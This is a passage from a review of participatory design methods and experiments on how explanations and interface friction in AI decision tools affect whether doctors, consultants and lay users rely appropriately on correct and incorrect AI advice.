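A scenario can also describe a whole situation instead of one evening. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues, 2026) used such "socio-technical scenarios" to assess XPRS, a prototype from Seoul National University that explains a person's polygenic risk score by showing which genes and variants raise or lower it. The score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate the person's inherited risk of a disease, in this case type 2 diabetes.

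The team followed Z-Inspection, a procedure in which experts from several fields assess an AI system together. They collected documents, met the tool's developers, and organised their notes under 11 headings:

- the system's aim
- the people involved
- what those people expect
- what worries them
- the setting
- the intended interaction between user and system
- the technology
- clinical studies
- intellectual property
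- the law
- ethical approval

Three groups then analysed the scenarios separately, to avoid influencing each other. Seven people considered ethics, law and human rights, five considered healthcare, and two considered the technology. The groups exchanged reports, restated their findings in the terms of the European Union's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, and made recommendations. Several of the problems they found concern trust.

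| Problem | How trust could go wrong | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has defined which medical decisions the score should support | Doctors may rely on it too much or too little | State who should use it, when and for what |
| The score can look like a diagnosis | Doctors may act on it without knowing how uncertain it is | Show the uncertainty and say what the score is not for |
| The model learned from Korean and Japanese data | Doctors may trust it for patients whom it fits poorly | Warn when a patient falls outside the training data |
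| Charts of genes are hard to read | Doctors may misinform patients | Give doctors and patients different explanations, and include factors such as weight and smoking |
| Accuracy may fall over time | Doctors may continue to trust a tool that has got worse | Alert doctors and suspend the tool if accuracy falls too low |

The groups also saw that some of these remedies could cause problems. Doctors may start to ignore warnings if they see too many, but too few would leave risks hidden.

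The process that Beuthan and colleagues call co-design was closer to an expert review. They list no patients among the participants. Two of the five people in the healthcare group had developed XPRS. Two others worked in hospital medicine, one in infectious diseases and one in kidney disease. The group recommended consulting diabetes specialists and primary care doctors.

The scenarios were also less specific than Joan's story. None of the 11 headings requires a particular wrong score and an account of what a doctor would do next. For example, a doctor might see a low genetic score for an overweight smoker and tell him not to worry. Working through this case could show whether doctors would notice that the score leaves out weight and smoking.

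Beuthan and colleagues report no changes to the interface, but the discussions did strengthen the team's view that explanations should be a main aim of the design rather than an addition. The groups also judged that XPRS was not ready for clinical use. The next step is a user study of whether its explanations improve understanding, decisions and the calibration of users' confidence. Until then, the case shows that experts can use scenarios to identify risks of over-reliance, but not that the recommended changes reduce it. It is also unclear how much the scenarios contributed. Beuthan and colleagues note that many of the problems are common to polygenic risk scores, so a literature search might have found them too.

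### Users, experts and language models as authors

*If You Had to Pitch Your Ideal Software* (Stadler, Katins and colleagues, 2025) compared scenarios written by 30 user experience specialists and 30 lay people. Each participant wrote one scenario, either unaided or with one of two versions of a writing assistant based on a language model. Two researchers rated the scenarios. Those that lay people wrote with the assistant were comparable to the specialists' in structure and clarity, and particularly good at addressing their audience.

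The comparison is limited because each of the six conditions had only about ten people and the specialists, unlike the other participants, had to write on behalf of someone else. A clear, well-structured scenario may also leave out the errors that matter most for trust.

The choice of users also affects the scenarios. In *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) asked members of the public to write scenarios about personal chatbots. The effects participants foresaw varied with their backgrounds and attitudes to AI. A workshop could therefore miss failures that sceptics would raise if it attracts only enthusiasts, or overlook the harm of rejecting good advice if it attracts only sceptics.

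Language models can produce many more stories than a workshop can, but people may still have to supply the ideas. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) used GPT-4 to write scenarios about the effects of AI on the media, working from a list of 50 types of impact identified in scenarios that people had written. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), language models wrote the stories and people identified the harms. The researchers measured the range of harms people named, not how likely or serious they were.

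Letting a model answer for the user at step 4 is riskier. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o could stand in for 30 people. Its writing and judgements showed hints of bias and lacked depth, so it did not simulate people's behaviour accurately. Newer models may do better, and the task did not involve AI advice. Still, a model that can write a convincing story about Ana may not accurately predict what a tired nurse would do.

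None of these studies shows whose scenarios best predict errors of trust. Researchers could test this by having nurses, designers and a language model write scenarios for the same tool. They could then watch other nurses use the tool and count how many of the observed errors appear in each set of scenarios.

### Weaknesses and remedies

Participants are guessing when they say what Ana would do, and people often guess wrongly even about themselves. The four pilots who expected to divert to Faro did. Participants' preferences can also mislead designers. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which, when the AI was wrong, people performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. If nurses choose between two screens at the end of a session, they may pick the one that leads to more mistakes.

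The remedy is to have people act instead of predicting how they would act. Diefenbach and colleagues include role play among their prototyping methods, and Beuthan and colleagues plan to measure decisions in their user study. For the triage tool, a researcher could give a nurse Joan's notes, the ranking, and one minute to decide, without revealing which version it was.

Vivid failures can also crowd out common ones. According to *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), audiences take scenarios seriously when they have a plausible plot and compelling characters. The same qualities can make a rare failure hard to forget. Detail can even make a story seem more likely when it should do the opposite, because two events can't be more probable together than either is alone:

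P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described asking one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's estimate was higher, although its scenario required both events.

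Using real incidents doesn't fully solve the problem. *AI LEGO* (2025), which presents a tool for planning AI systems, adapted five scenarios from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. Small, everyday errors are less likely to appear in such a collection.

One remedy is to rate scenarios before choosing which to design for. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, survey respondents judged each scenario's severity, plausibility, magnitude and effect on vulnerable people. This separates how bad a failure would be from how likely it seems, but vivid details can inflate plausibility ratings too. Records of the tool's errors are a better guide to frequency. They might show that Joan's case happens once a year, while outdated blood pressure readings put three patients a day slightly too low in the ranking. The second problem would then affect about 1,100 patients a year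 and deserve its own scenario.

Whoever writes a scenario also decides which errors can appear in it. Barnett and colleagues quote the researcher Cynthia Selin, who wrote that scenarios are "always selective and political". A vendor might leave out failures that would hurt sales, but a well-meaning writer can leave out just as much. If none of the nurses had thought of beta blockers, version B would not exist, and the group would have had no reason to add the words about medicines.

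*Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) describes Seamful XAI, a process meant to make the search for failures more systematic. Participants imagine a breakdown, look for its causes at each stage of the system's development and use, and then use what they find in the design. In Joan's case, they would trace the wrong ranking to the decision to leave medicines out of the data, and tell nurses about the gap. Researchers tried the process with 43 people who use AI and reported benefits, but participants still have to think of the breakdown first.

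Another remedy is to use real data. In *Towards A Process Model for Co-Creating AI Experiences* (2021), pairs of designers and AI engineers built scenarios around data from users instead of inventing the details. The study of AI that writes code recommends showing examples of what the system can do, including its limitations and errors. Its participants had kept asking about the model's abilities to make sure that the scenario was realistic. Real outputs can reveal failures that nobody in the session would have imagined, but designers can collect them only once they have a working model, after they have made the earliest design decisions.

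## Co-design workshops on explanations and trust

A scenario can show where users need an explanation, but someone still has to design it. When users sketch the explanation themselves, designers learn what users want to see, but not whether it would help them reject bad advice. In one pair of workshops, the researchers' conclusions contradicted what the users wanted.

### Sketching explanations for a prescription tool

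Naiseh (2021), in *C-XAI*, a doctoral thesis, describes what followed the think-aloud study in which doctors and pharmacists skipped or misapplied an AI tool's explanations. Eight other practitioners from UK cancer departments joined one of two online sessions, with four people in each. The researchers recruited new people because the earlier participants already knew the purpose of the study. Each session lasted about two hours:

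1. A researcher spent 10 minutes presenting AI decision tools and the errors from the think-aloud study.
2. For 25 minutes, participants discussed how AI could help them at work, read cards describing the kinds of explanation, and talked through situations in which they might use the prescription tool.
3. For 40 minutes, each participant sketched alone on a blank electronic page.
4. For 45 minutes, participants presented their sketches and criticised one another's ideas.

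Naiseh sorted the ideas into four groups.

| Group | What the design does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | Shows a summary first, with the detail a level below | A short written summary of a local and a counterfactual explanation, which opens to show both in full |
| Control | Lets users choose, order, group or recalculate what they see | A setting that leaves out example cases from before 2010, because healthcare and lifestyles have changed |
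| Cues | Marks what matters, or how good the explanation is | A note that the patient's profile lacks some information |
| Adaptation | Changes the explanation to suit the case | A chart that puts smoking at the top when the patient smokes |

Some of these ideas could help users tell good advice from bad. The note about missing information would appear only when something was missing, giving a pharmacist a reason to doubt that recommendation. Another participant added a label saying that medical experts had validated the explanation, and thought it would be "handy to make people trust the explanation". That label could appear beside both right and wrong recommendations, so it might raise trust without helping users tell them apart. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) urges designers to choose reliable cues for this reason, and raises the question of how to protect users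 from deceptive attempts to earn their trust.

Colours can mislead too. Participants used green, yellow and red to mark high, moderate and low confidence, and an illustration of their ideas labels 55% confidence as "moderate", though with only two possible recommendations that is barely better than chance. A participant in the think-aloud study had been happy with 44%, and a reassuring label could encourage the same misreading.

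Simplifying an explanation can also hide evidence of an error. Six of the eight participants grouped related features, for example by combining everything about smoking into one value. Suppose a patient's years of smoking push the tool 30 points towards rejecting a prescription, while the years since she quit push it 25 points towards confirming it. A single bar for smoking would show only 5 points. The pharmacist would have little reason to look at smoking and might not notice that the tool had the wrong quit date.

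Two participants wanted to see only features with at least 15% of the influence on the AI's reasoning. If one feature has 30%, another has 20% and five more have 10% each, this cutoff hides half of the total influence. The shorter list may still be the better design if nobody would read the longer one, but a sketch isn't enough to determine that.

### Faster work or a deliberate pause

Naiseh drew five design principles from the think-aloud study and the workshops together.

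| Principle | What practitioners did | What Naiseh proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Skipped explanations that didn't interest them, and sketched ones that came in small pieces | A message that several experts have used the explanation to judge the recommendation |
| Challenging habits | Lost interest in explanations that looked alike | Showing the explanation before the recommendation, and teaching users what they lose by ignoring it |
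| Attention guidance | Read selectively, and sketched colours, arrows and summaries | Leading the user's eye from one part of the explanation to the next |
| Friction | Looked for ways to finish sooner | Warning users who have read only briefly, and spreading the decision over several steps |
| Training and learning | Misread explanations, and added links to medical databases | Teaching users to interpret explanations before they rely on them |

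The conflict is sharpest over whether to slow users down. Practitioners sketched ways to work faster and to choose what they saw. Naiseh took their wish for speed as a possible sign that they were avoiding the explanations, and concluded that designers might need to slow users down. Naiseh also warned that letting users choose what they see could bias their trust. For example, one practitioner wanted to exclude patients' age from future explanations, but would then be less likely to notice if the tool gave age too much weight.

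But wanting to work faster isn't necessarily avoidance. An experienced pharmacist may know which few facts decide most cases, and reading the rest may add nothing. The workshops didn't test whether people who read less also accept more wrong recommendations, which researchers would need to know to tell which interpretation is right.

The time that friction adds also matters. Suppose a pharmacist checks 150 prescriptions a day and the tool is wrong about three of them. A 20-second pause on every prescription takes 50 minutes a day. Pausing only on the 15 prescriptions where the tool is least confident takes five minutes, but misses any error the tool makes with high confidence. The delay affects pharmacists and patients, so they have a strong claim to a say in which arrangement to use.

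The principles reflect the researchers' judgement at least as much as the practitioners'. Naiseh started from research on correcting biases and on nudging, which means influencing people's choices by changing how the options are presented. The sketches support attention guidance and parts of engagement fairly directly, but none that Naiseh describes slows the user down.

Friction may still be a good idea. People are unlikely to ask for a remedy for biases they don't notice, and they may handle wrong advice better with designs they like less, as in an experiment mentioned earlier. But when a principle goes against what users ask for, support for it has to come from theory and experiments, not the workshop.

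Naiseh recognised that several of the principles could backfire. Users who feel that a system has taken away their freedom may reject its explanations. A message about what other experts did is meant to get people to read the explanations, but it may lead them to copy the experts' decisions. Guiding users' attention may also steer them towards accepting or rejecting the recommendation.

Researchers could raise this conflict with the practitioners by showing them a sketch of a design that adds friction and asking when they would accept that friction. They might agree to a pause for a high dose of chemotherapy but not for a routine repeat prescription. They might also suggest a quicker check that serves the same purpose.

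### From five principles to a design method

Naiseh built the principles into a design method called C-XAI, short for Calibrated-XAI. It has four phases:

1. **Identification.** An analyst recruits users and specialists, lists the tasks in which the AI gives advice, and finds out which explanations users need for each one.
2. **Assessment.** The analyst and an AI expert assess each explanation technique. A wider group, including a psychologist and an expert in the users' field, then predicts how users might skip or misapply it.
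3. **Selection and implementation.** Designers choose principles that address those risks and build a prototype.
4. **Evaluation.** Users try the prototype, and the team revises it.

For example, a team might consider LIME, an algorithm that estimates which features most affected a single prediction. The AI expert would note that a LIME explanation applies only to that prediction. The wider group might then predict that a doctor who sees that age mattered for one patient will assume it always matters, so the designers would choose the training principle and explain the limit to users.

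The method makes a team ask, before building an explanation, how people might misuse it. It also creates a lot of paperwork. Each technique requires five assessment sheets and five risk sheets, so a system with three tasks and four techniques per task would require 120 sheets. Five participants in the evaluation worried about how quickly the effort would grow.

Naiseh calls the method participatory, but users take part mainly in the first and last phases. Specialists predict the risks, and designers choose the principles. In the terms used earlier, this is closer to user research than to participatory design. If a team must choose between speed and friction, designers make the first choice without users.

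### What the evaluation of C-XAI found

Naiseh first asked six experts, in fields such as machine learning and psychology, to review the method. They called it practical and complete, but asked for more examples, a glossary and shorter guidelines. Fourteen other people then worked in two groups of seven, each with an analyst, an AI expert, a designer, a psychologist, a senior doctor or pharmacist, and two practitioners acting as users. The groups started at the assessment phase because a health technology company had already studied its users' needs.

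In sessions of three to four hours, participants designed explanations for a prescription tool that used LIME. The main risks they identified were that users might find the explanations too complex or misread them. The designers divided each explanation into levels of detail to reduce complexity. They also added an introduction, which users had to complete before using the tool, to prevent misreading.

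Three people who had already used an AI prescription tool then tried the prototypes on ten prescription scenarios. They found the introduction confusing and didn't want to spend time learning about explanations before using them, so the designers moved it to a separate view that users could open when they wanted help. The same conflict had come up in the sketching workshops, but here the designers followed the users' preference. The change may have spared users a nuisance or removed the only safeguard against misreading the explanations.

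The team planned to measure how often these three users followed the AI's advice and how often they decided correctly, but Naiseh gives no figures. Three people working through ten cases each would make only 30 decisions, too few to compare two designs with any confidence. One participant said, "we still cannot assure that these designs would work in real-world scenarios".

It is also unclear whether C-XAI did better than ordinary design work. Naiseh's list of participants assigns one group of seven to a "user-centred approach" and the other to C-XAI, and the questionnaire was meant to cover design with and without the method. But the results describe both groups as following C-XAI and include no comparison between them. Participants said the method was useful and helped them focus on users' errors. Some of this praise may be due to the structured session with specialists from several fields,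 which another method could also provide.

Naiseh presents C-XAI as a starting point and states that it is not meant to guarantee better calibration. In a later article on the method, *C-XAI*, Naiseh, Simkute and colleagues (2024) conclude from a two-stage evaluation that it has the potential to help designers.

### Consultants, workers and students

Weitz, Schlagowski and colleagues (*Explaining It Your Way*, 2024) spent a day with five Estonian unemployment consultants who already used OTT, an AI tool that predicts how likely an unemployed person is to find a job within 180 days. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (*The AI-DEC*, 2024) met 16 workers one at a time and had them assemble explanations from a deck of cards. Degachi, Mehrotra and colleagues (*Practising Appropriate Trust in Human-Centred AI Design*, 2024) ran three workshops in Delft with graduate students who worked on AI projects.

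| Study | Participants | Materials | Output | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naiseh | 8 doctors and pharmacists | Presentation of errors, explanation cards, mock-up, blank pages | Four groups of design ideas | Sketches and discussions |
| Weitz and colleagues | 5 unemployment consultants | Fictional users, map of a working day, paper | Two paper prototypes | Prototypes, notes and a final discussion |
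| Lee and colleagues | 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management | XAI Question Bank and design cards | Explanations for each workplace | Designs and interviews |
| Degachi and colleagues | 13 graduate students | Workbook, diabetes care scenario, maps of stakeholders and the design process | Three ways of understanding appropriate trust | Workbooks, maps and discussions |

None of these workshops could show that a design calibrates trust, because participants judged ideas for explanations rather than deciding whether to accept correct and incorrect advice. Workshops are better at producing design ideas, helping people put their concerns into words, and showing where people in different roles have different needs.

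The cards that Lee and colleagues designed show some of these differences clearly. Participants first chose their most important questions from the XAI Question Bank. They then picked cards for an explanation's content, its form (such as a list or diagram), when it should appear, and whether users could reply. One radiologist designed two versions. Experts would get a ranked list of alternative diagnoses with performance figures, only on request. Trainees would get causes and examples after every result, and could ask questions. A single explanation for everybody would probably serve one of these groups poorly.

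Needs also varied with how much power the AI had. The healthcare workers made the final decisions themselves, and mostly designed explanations to improve their performance. In the management group, where systems set people's shifts or screened job applicants, workers wanted explanations that gave them back some control. One restaurant or shop worker at a multinational chain designed an explanation that would appear when the AI was uncertain, show what it had done so far, and prompt the worker to step in. This friction is promising because it interrupts people only when there is a reason to, but it depends on the AI detecting its own uncertainty.

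### When workshops aim at acceptance

Workshops about trust can easily become efforts to get people to use a tool. The Estonian consultants trusted OTT partly because its predictions usually matched their own, and partly because they trusted its developers. Neither reason shows that a particular prediction is right. If a consultant and OTT both underestimate the same kind of client, their agreement will seem to confirm the wrong prediction.

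The consultants rarely used OTT's predictions in conversations with clients because they couldn't explain them. Working in two groups, they designed pop-up text to explain each factor and suggest what the client could do about it. One consultant said at the end, "I think I will use it more." Using OTT more is an improvement if the consultant had been ignoring good predictions, but it could be harmful if OTT is unreliable for some clients. Weitz and colleagues didn't compare the consultants' reliance on OTT with its accuracy.

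The sample explanations show how a helpful explanation could encourage too much trust. In one, the consultants wrote that having no driving licence statistically lowers a person's chances of finding work in rural areas. In another, they wrote that the client would find it harder to get a job because fewer workplaces were within reach. The second explanation is easier to give a client and may well be true, but OTT predicts from patterns in past records, which do not establish that cause. A consultant could find the second explanation convincing even when the prediction was wrong.

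A human resources director in the card study wanted detailed explanations at first, with examples of what the AI could do, and shorter ones as workers came to know and trust it. Shorter explanations would save time, and people need less help with a familiar screen. But Naiseh's principle of challenging habits suggests that people may stop checking a tool just as they get used to it. A designer could shorten routine explanations but still draw attention to anything unusual about a case.

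Even the Delft students, whose workshops were about appropriate trust, often discussed how to increase trust. One suggested that an AI with a body might be more convincing than a website, and that believable, natural interaction makes an agent trustworthy. Yet a convincing manner can also lead people to trust a bad system. Another student came much closer to calibration by describing a patient who can judge when to believe the AI and when not to.

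Degachi and colleagues grouped the students' ideas under three headings: ethical development, communicating trustworthiness, and interactivity. The headings could help a design team notice that it has considered privacy but not how to tell users what the system can't do. But all three include ideas for increasing users' trust, so a team would still need to ask whether each idea helps users distrust the system when they should.

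### Who is missing from the room

A workshop can reveal conflicts only between people who are present or whom the participants think to represent. The Delft students discussed an AI tool that would alert a doctor if a patient stopped taking insulin. They suggested showing the doctor only the alert rather than all the patient's data. This is a thoughtful compromise between safety and privacy, but no patients or practising doctors took part. A patient might prefer a reminder over a call from the doctor, and a doctor might not trust an alert without seeing the data behind it.

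The Estonian workshop had a similar gap. The consultants saw no serious problem with fairness because they decided how to use OTT's predictions. Weitz and colleagues cite research showing that job-profiling tools are more likely to misclassify people from minorities as at high risk of long-term unemployment. If OTT made this mistake, consultants could over-rely on its predictions for those clients. Weitz and colleagues recommend including clients in future design work, which could reveal such errors if the clients knew about them or could compare their experiences.

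### How facilitators and groups shape the output

Facilitators influence what participants draw, starting with how they describe the problem. *Explainable recommendation*, the protocol for the prescription study, starts from evidence that explanations haven't improved calibration and have introduced new errors. Participants in the sketching workshops heard about those errors before they drew anything. Their interest in shorter, clearer explanations may partly be a response to what they heard.

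The Estonian consultants often lacked words for their problems with OTT, so the researchers suggested five, which helped the discussion: explainability, trust, fairness, control and ethics. But the researchers' observation sheets covered the same topics, so it is hard to know which the consultants would have raised unprompted. In the card study, workers also had a deck of suggested answers, although they could add their own. The radiologist used a blank card to request a list of possible outcomes ranked by probability.

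Giving participants no starting material isn't a good solution either. One consultant knew what she wanted from OTT but found it hard to give an example. Researchers could instead vary the introduction, telling one group about people who accepted wrong advice, another about people who rejected right advice, and a third about neither. If only the first group asked for warnings and extra checks, the introduction would probably be the cause.

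Other participants matter too. Eight people who have talked to one another don't provide eight independent opinions. Survey statisticians use a formula for this, in which n is the number of people, m is the size of each group, and r is how strongly opinions within a group resemble one another, from 0 to 1:

effective number of opinions = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If eight people work in groups of four and answers within a group correlate at r = 0.5, the effective sample size is 8 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.5), or 3.2. This r is only a guess, but the calculation shows why "six of eight participants" can sound stronger than it is. Naiseh reduced the influence of group members on each other by having people sketch alone before they compared designs, though they had already spent 25 minutes in discussion.

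Agreement between separate groups is better evidence than agreement within one group. The two Estonian groups independently chose text over graphics because their software already showed them so many charts. But all five consultants came from one department, and people who use different software might choose differently. Lee et al. avoided peer pressure by meeting workers individually, but this meant participants had no coworkers to point out flaws in a design. Focus groups may not make up for peer pressure by producing more ideas, since the one in Klünder's study produced fewer distinct needs per person than interviews did.

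Facilitators can address calibration in a workshop by asking participants to draw each explanation twice, once for a correct recommendation and once for a wrong one. If the two drawings are identical, the explanation gives users no way to tell the recommendations apart. If they differ, the designers still have to find out whether the real system would produce that difference. This is especially difficult with language models, which write a new explanation each time and can be just as fluent when they are wrong, so participants would need to work with a collection of the model's actual answers, including wrong ones.

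## Experiments on the interface designs that these methods recommend

In interviews and workshops, users ask for explanations, confidence figures and answers to their questions, while the researchers who watch them often recommend features that slow people down. Experiments can show whether these features help people reject wrong advice from the AI without rejecting right advice. Researchers have run many such experiments, but nearly always on interfaces they designed themselves, so the results are more direct evidence about the features than about the participatory methods that recommend them.

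### Explanations in medical decisions

Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023), the team behind the prescription workshops, also tested explanations on a larger group in *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*. They asked 41 medical practitioners to confirm or reject chemotherapy prescriptions. An AI tool gave right and wrong recommendations, either without an explanation or with a local, global, counterfactual or example-based one. Practitioners found two of the four kinds easier to understand than the others. The team also warns that explanations in general can lead to over-reliance. Trust was self-reported, according to Lu's catalogue entry on the experiment, *Clinical decision support*, so the warning is not an estimate of how much more wrong advice people follow when they see explanations.

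Many studies of clinicians rely on such ratings. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) reviewed ten studies in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*. Explanations raised trust in five studies and had no clear effect in three. In the other two, the effect depended on the explanation. This count doesn't show whether trust rose in cases where it was warranted.

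Xu, Hu and colleagues scored people's decisions in a much larger experiment, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025). They asked 623 people without medical training whether each of 12 moles was a melanoma or harmless. Participants judged each mole once with an AI's prediction and once without. Each person saw ten right predictions and two wrong ones, in one of four displays. The written explanations came from GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, and DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same main figures from it.

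| Display | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With a heat map of the important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. People followed the AI more but got no better at telling its good advice from its bad. When the AI was wrong, written explanations did more harm than the prediction alone, a statistically significant difference (p = .035).

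Written explanations still had the best overall score, because the AI was usually right. Compared with the prediction alone, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If p is the share of predictions that are right, and people react in the same way whatever that share is, written explanations come out ahead when

4.8p > 6.5(1 − p), or p > 0.58

Because the AI in the experiment was right 83% of the time, a team that looked only at final accuracy would have chosen the design with the worst over-reliance.

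Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin conditions. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy. The researchers take this as evidence that expertise protects against over-reliance.

However, the accuracy of physicians who were right only about one time in nine could not fall much. A physician who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has over-relied on the AI, but their score doesn't change. Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students, who were more likely than the physicians to be right only when the AI was right. This supports their view, although students would also solve fewer of the cases that the AI gets wrong because they know less.

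Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best when they saw only the AI's prediction. The prediction alone raised physicians' accuracy by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 with written explanations, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = .27). Written explanations made physicians' confidence track their accuracy more closely than it did without AI (r = .49 compared with .08).

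### When the same explanation helps one clinician and misleads another

Averages can hide opposite reactions among participants. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one doctor to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. The participants judged 65 images without AI help, 65 with an AI's estimate, and 65 with the estimate and an explanation that compared parts of the image with images from the AI's training.

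| | Alone | With the AI's estimate | With the estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate when clinicians relied on an AI estimate that was better than their own, or didn't rely on one that was worse. Adding explanations significantly raised confidence, but did not significantly raise accuracy (d = 0.26), trust, reliance or appropriate reliance. The study had ten participants, too few to rule out a useful effect on these outcomes.

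Individual clinicians differed widely. With explanations, one clinician's agreement with the AI rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Clinicians who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve more, but none of the factors the researchers had asked about beforehand, including age, experience and opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit. This is a problem for co-design because a workshop could easily attract mostly people who are helped by a particular explanation, and the designers would have no way of knowing.

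The AI's average error was only 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying it. When they had explanations, they under-relied on the AI about twice as often as they over-relied on it, so adding friction would probably have been the wrong remedy.

Explanations in clinicians' own terms may work better. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed moles with an AI's prediction alone and with added explanations modelled on how dermatologists reason. The explanations raised their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles, from 79.9% to 82.7% (d = 0.29). With explanations, 34 of the 76 dermatologists did better, but 20 did worse.

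*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, an earlier study of this kind of system, found that the system's explanations closely matched dermatologists' own and raised dermatologists' trust. Together, the two studies are encouraging for designers who start from how users think. But both compare explanations with no explanations, so they don't show that using dermatologists' terms caused the improvements. Higher accuracy also doesn't show whether the dermatologists rejected more wrong predictions or just accepted more right ones.

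### Telling users where a system fails

Participants in scenario work and reviews of AI tools often recommend telling users about a system's limitations. The skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues tested this by giving participants one of five introductions:

- no example predictions
- two examples in which the AI was confident
- two examples in which it was not
- one of each
- one of each, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction for the same mole

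Compared with seeing no examples, seeing them affected how closely people's trust in individual predictions matched the system's performance, but only on three of six performance measures. Whether the examples showed a confident or an unconfident AI made no difference. The examples had no reliable effect on answers to a general trust questionnaire.

The introductions explained about 3% of the variation in how well participants' trust matched performance. The set of 15 cases that a participant happened to see explained about 31%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience with a system matters more than what people hear about it beforehand.

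Part of that 31% may come from how calibration error is calculated. Two people who both rate their trust at 70 out of 100 will have calibration errors of 0 and 20 if the AI was right in 70% of the cases one saw and 90% of the cases the other saw. Which set of cases people saw explained only about 6% of the variation in their trust ratings.

Participants' trust also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, but nobody told them which predictions were wrong. An introduction to a system's failures might work better if users later found out when it had failed. The study can't show whether the demonstration reduced over-reliance, because participants rated predictions but didn't make their own diagnoses.

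### Making people think before they see advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested friction with 199 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with a lower-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavour. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time.

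Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one also showed a warning when the AI was uncertain. Three other designs added friction by making participants click to see the suggestion, decide for themselves before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Each participant tried two designs, and some had no AI for part of the study. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient on questions where the AI was wrong.

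| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Designs with friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made a different mistake | – | 27% | 26% |

Friction reduced over-reliance by a quarter (d = 0.36), though people who faced it still did much worse than people without AI. The three kinds of friction did not differ significantly. When Buçinca and colleagues scored the choices of ingredient and replacement together, over-reliance was 26% with friction and 30% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

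Friction may also have made people reject some good advice. Across all questions, participants picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with friction and 56% without, so the gains on wrong advice must have come with losses elsewhere. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the success rates when it was right were roughly

- ordinary designs: (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) ÷ 0.75 = 0.72, or 72%
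- friction: (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) ÷ 0.75 = 0.67, or 67%

These figures are approximate because the published percentages are adjusted averages, but they suggest that friction made people somewhat warier of correct advice as well as incorrect advice.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The evidence is mainly a correlation. Participants who did better when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust the system less. On average, people rated their wish to use the system at 3.62 out of 5 with friction and 3.78 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. They rated the designs with friction as significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64). The conflict between what people like and what helps them is probably real, but these ratings don't suggest that most users would reject designs with friction.

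Friction also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, friction raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient to replace, so the gap appeared only when they also had to choose a good replacement. The elaboration likelihood model predicts this kind of gap.

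Later evidence is mixed. In the skin experiments, Xu and colleagues had some participants decide before seeing the AI's prediction and others decide with it in view. Final accuracy was about the same. Seeing the AI first increased the share of people who were right only when the AI was right, by an average of 8.4 percentage points among lay people, which was not statistically significant, and by 19 points among physicians who had written explanations. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. This seems sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the recommendation implies.

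*Engaging with AI* (2025) had 108 people make decisions about managing diabetes, first with plain AI advice and then with an added feature. It measured how much more often people followed right advice than wrong advice. Written explanations increased this difference slightly, but the increase could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that people became better at judging the advice. Asking for human feedback changed little, and displaying past performance may have slightly reduced the difference. With six features to test on 108 people, the study could have missed moderate effects.

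### Questions instead of statements

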